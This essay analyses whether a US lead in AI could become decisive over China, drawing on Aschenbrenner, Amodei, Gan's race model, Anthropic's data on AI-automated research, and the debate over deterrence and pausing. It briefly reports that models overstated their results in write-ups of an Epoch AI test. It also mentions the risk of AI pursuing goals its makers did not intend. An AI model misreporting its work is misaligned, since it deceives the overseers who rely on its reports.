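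These results suggest that a new cyber capability might remain exclusive to the United States for roughly four to eight months, assuming American and Chinese agencies take equally long to put a model to use. If Chinese agencies took four months longer, the period would be eight to twelve months, but nobody outside China can judge whether they do. Stolen parameters or successful distillation could shorten the period, and tighter control of access might lengthen it.

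An agency's operations in those months can have longer-lasting effects. For example, it might gain hidden access to a network and keep it after the rival has an equally good model. But the rival could then use that model to search for intruders and repair the flaws that let them in. American agencies might also gain a new advantage with each generation of models, as long as US labs stay ahead and the new models can defeat defences that the previous ones could not.

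## Whether a lead could become decisive

A new cyber model might give the United States an advantage for four to eight months, until China gets a similar model and the contest continues. Some people in the AI industry expect that the trailing country will eventually stop catching up. The leader would then gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to overcome all rivals whatever they do, and it would matter little how well any country's armed forces had adopted earlier AI.

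### The argument from a small lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI models to become able to do AI research. The leading lab could then run enormous numbers of automated researchers, which would speed up its progress and turn a lead of months into a large gap in ability. The leading country would use its better AI to invent weapons and disable its rival's networks. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an unofficial digest, he predicted AI that could do any remote job by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI about a year later.

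Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks the US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or even "a lead of mere months" if AI improved fast enough, could be equally decisive.

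Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes a similar argument more cautiously. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help make smarter AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. Its owner could assign 10 million each to planning military strategy, making drones and researching weapons. He writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

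Three years is much longer than the current American lead. Amodei's comparison applies only if Chinese labs fall much further behind, or if AI development speeds up so much that a few months bring as much progress as years do now.

### How much AI research AI can do

Labs already use AI for much of their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, but the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

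Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and the result is easy to check. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that spent two days trying about 700 changes to a training program. About 20 of them helped, for a total improvement of about 11 percent.

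Anthropic also gave Claude agents the more open-ended problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the expected worst and best results. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

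Choosing what to try next is harder for AI. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models what they would have done. In 64 percent of cases, another Claude model that could see how the work had turned out judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

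Inventing a new method seems to be harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weak evidence about invention.

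This was a single task, and a model that fails at something in October may succeed by spring. Labs could also speed up a great deal without inventive models. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work Claude is good at.

The parts of the work that AI does not speed up still limit the total gain. If AI does four fifths of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the four fifths instantly, the job would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has run into this limit because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

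Computing power would limit even a fully automated lab, because experiments take chips and time no matter who designs them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* predicts that self-improving AI will cut the time an innovation takes from months to seconds. That is implausible for any improvement that requires training a large model. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei forecasts that AI may be only one to two years from building its next generation by itself.

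### When months become a large gap

As AI progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger gap in ability. A six-month lead makes the leader's models twice as able as a rival's if ability doubles every six months, but 64 times as able if it doubles every month.

The rival speeds up too, though, and it learns from the leader. An early Anthropic pitch to investors predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the pitch as an example of belief in an insurmountable lead. So far, there is little sign of such a lead between countries. Chinese labs were still only months behind in late 2026, although AI had taken over more and more of the work at American labs. The prediction could still come true, and American labs'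 unreleased models may be further ahead than public tests show.

The economist Gan (2026) formally models such a race in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan measures AI ability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1 at full speed. Better AI speeds up research and computing power doubles every six months, so the second half of the scale takes only about three months.

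The follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways:

follower's progress per month = its own research + 0.106 × (leader's ability − follower's ability)

The second term is diffusion, meaning everything the follower learns from the leader. It closes about a tenth of the gap each month and, at the start, supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because as the gap narrows it has less to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slower research.

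Gan calculated the 81 percent diffusion figure rather than measuring it, using the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speeds, a four-month lag with the same catch-up time would imply 94 percent diffusion, and an eight-month lag would imply 58 percent.

Diffusion brings the follower closer to the leader but cannot take it past. To overtake the leader, the follower needs its own research, which in the model runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed for the same ability and date. A leader could therefore stay ahead while devoting less than 1 percent of its growing compute to research, compared with 50 percent when researching at full speed. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12.

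The table shows what happens in Gan's equations if both sides go at full speed.

| Month | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Gap | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 6 months |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 5.7 months |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 4.9 months |

The follower's lag shrinks by about a month, but the gap in ability grows elevenfold. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could become a very large lead in ability, and it means the usual estimates of the lag in months could fail to show the change. If the leader's AI then stopped improving, the follower would take another nine or ten months to catch up.

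The result depends on Gan's assumption that research becomes ten times as productive between the two ends of the scale. If research gets harder as fast as AI models improve, the gap will grow much less. Gan's model also leaves out theft, and it doesn't include armed forces, so it cannot show how much a gap of 0.65 would matter in a war.

### From better AI to military power

The Gulf War comparison leaves out the years between inventing a weapon and using it. By 1991 the coalition had already built its guided bombs and stealth aircraft and trained people to use them. If a lab's AI suddenly designed weapons 30 years ahead of their time, the lab's country would still have to build them and train people to use them.

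Horowitz told ChinaTalk that even a fully funded programme for advanced missiles soon reaches the limits of its factories, which the Pentagon cannot expand quickly. Redirecting money can also be slow. The Pentagon needed more than 40 briefings to Congress to move 0.05 percent of its budget to thousands of cheap autonomous weapons. Joshi said in the same discussion that Britain's Royal Air Force does not expect an autonomous fighter to be viable before 2040. Horowitz bets that militaries underestimate how fast the AI will improve, but he thinks they may be right about how long the aircraft will take to design and build.

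Aschenbrenner expects automated factories to remove these limits, but he does not claim they would do so within months. He thinks the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals' within a decade at most, and that older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". In Gan's model, the follower has similar AI less than a year after the leader. Unless the leader's AI then keeps improving faster than the follower's, the follower can start building its own factories before the leader's have had much effect.

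A lead of months could be decisive only through something faster than broad deployment. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might give a decisive advantage "even before being broadly deployed", mainly by hacking a rival's military to shut it down. He also mentions small drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, and new biological weapons. Horowitz thinks people overestimate how easily a cyber weapon can get into a well-defended network, and notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, was very hard to achieve. Since he spoke, AI models have broken into a hardened test network without help, which weakens that part of his objection. But shutting down a whole military would mean attacking many different networks at the same time, including some with no outside connection, and keeping them down until the war was over.

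Horowitz also doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive at a single moment. He thinks AI may keep improving gradually, and that people could still be arguing in 15 years about whether it counts as AGI. This is a good objection to treating AGI as a definite endpoint, but it does not rule out a decisive lead. Ability also rises without a sudden jump in Gan's model, but the gap becomes large within 18 months.

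Horowitz thinks being second in AI could also be valuable. The follower keeps its ships, missiles and soldiers, and its AI may be good enough to find weaknesses in its own networks or control its drones. It may not need to match the leader in every field to defend itself. The US war with Iran shows that even a much weaker opponent can prevent a stronger one from getting what it wants.

Horowitz's remaining objection is that a breakthrough in a lab does not mean a government has adopted it. But sufficiently advanced AI could speed up adoption. Today, a headquarters has to train its staff to use a model and redesign their work around it. An AI that could do a whole staff job might need little more than access to the data and a commander's instructions. Advanced AI could also improve existing weapons, for example by writing better guidance software for thousands of drones.

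The argument that a lead could become decisive is most convincing for work done entirely on computers. Even for that work, officials have to decide what the AI may do, and testing takes time. At Anthropic, where nearly everyone is keen to use AI, faster models have produced more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic also says that self-improving AI would not by itself immediately change how industry produces goods.

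### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that better AI could let one country overcome all rivals. Horowitz warns how dangerous it would be for China to start a war with the United States, whose second-strike forces could survive an attack and hit back. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat even these forces. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage them, and automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

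Such an attack would have to work almost perfectly. If the rival had 300 nuclear warheads and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, three would get through on average. The attacker could not test the whole plan in advance, and its leaders would have to trust an AI's estimate with their own cities at stake. The rival could also respond to the first signs of danger by building more missiles or preparing to launch them earlier. The interceptors and drones on Aschenbrenner's list of methods would also have to be mass-produced, which takes time.

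Amodei is less sure than Aschenbrenner. He worries that powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches, but he treats this as a risk to guard against and accepts that deterrence may still work. Doubts about a country's second-strike forces could put it under pressure in a crisis, even if attacking it were still unsafe. That would give the leader a serious military advantage, though well short of a decisive one.

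### Theft and chips

A rival could catch up suddenly by stealing the leader's model. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that security at American labs was so poor that China could steal the first automated AI researcher and use it to start its own rapid progress. He thought China might even get ahead if it also took less care over safety. His argument for a decisive lead therefore depends on the labs keeping their models and methods secret, which they have only partly done.

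The thief would still need chips to run large numbers of automated researchers, which is why Amodei emphasizes export controls. He estimated that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, too many to smuggle. If China got them anyway, it and the United States might have equally good AI. Amodei thinks China could then take a commanding lead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. So even Amodei, who argues that leading labs matter, expects the advantage between countries with equal AI to depend on how they use it.

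### How timing divides the two camps

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first to develop superintelligence gains power over everyone else. Its proponents expect superintelligence soon, some between 2026 and 2029. Proponents of the extinction doctrine also expect fast progress but predict that nobody will be able to control the result. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks more gradually and does not produce a military technology that lets one country defeat all others.

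These expectations about speed explain much of the disagreement over labs and adoption. People who expect automated AI research by 2028 think a ten-year military reform would come too late to matter. A six-month lead seems trivial to those who expect AI to follow electricity's timetable, as Ding and Dafoe suggest it might, because they expect organisational change to take decades. Either view is reasonable if its forecast is right. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that Amodei might be right about the pace of AI, and that his own point was how uncertain that pace is.

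Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

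That distinction fits the evidence on AI research well. Claude is far better than people at speeding up a program, where success can be timed, but models did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a method. The distinction also fits military uses. An attempt to break into a network clearly succeeds or fails, whereas a commander may never know whether a different plan would have worked better. If models remain much better at tasks with clear measures of success, a lab lead should bring large advantages in cyber operations and some kinds of engineering, while adoption should matter more in most other areas. But models may improve at open-ended work too, and Anthropic's results on choosing the next step suggest that they are improving.

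Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan recommend reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For a country worried about a rival's lead, resilience would include making power grids and communications harder to disable, which is useful whichever forecast is right.

### The danger of racing for it

Trying to win a decisive lead may be dangerous even for the likely winner. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in no country's interest. They present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did. In their example, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

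They object that racing adds dangers for everyone, including the winner. A country in a hurry might build AI that its makers can't control and that pursues goals they did not intend. A small group might also use the AI to seize power. If these dangers cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, each country would do best to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The numbers are only illustrative, but the case for racing does depend on how large the dangers are.

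Another danger is preventive war. Leaders who believe that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage have a reason to attack first, even if they are wrong. Horowitz thinks a surprise attack over AGI is very unlikely. The attacker would have to be almost certain that it could not catch up, know what to hit and when, and accept the risk of nuclear retaliation. The Modern War Institute adds that governments may find it hard to tell how close a rival is. American and British aircraft detected radioactive traces from the Soviet Union's secret first atomic test, but progress in AI leaves no such traces. That uncertainty makes a confident attack harder, but it could also lead a frightened government to assume that its rival is close to a decisive advantage.

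Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be dangerous, but he sees that as a reason to build a long lead. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety, while one with a two-month lead would have no time to spare. He doubts that a treaty could hold, because each side would have so much to gain by breaking it. However, trying to build a long lead may push the rival to race harder, which would shorten the lead and leave less time for safety.

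Gan examines the alternative, an agreement by both countries to pause. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race and 27 percent after a 12-month joint pause spent on safety research. Both figures depend on assumed risks, so the size of the reduction deserves little weight. The more useful result is that the longer a pause lasts, the faster a follower that secretly resumed work could catch the leader, because chips keep accumulating. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause but only about six after two years. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating sooner as the pause went on. Anthropic supports a pause that every leading lab can verify, but warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.
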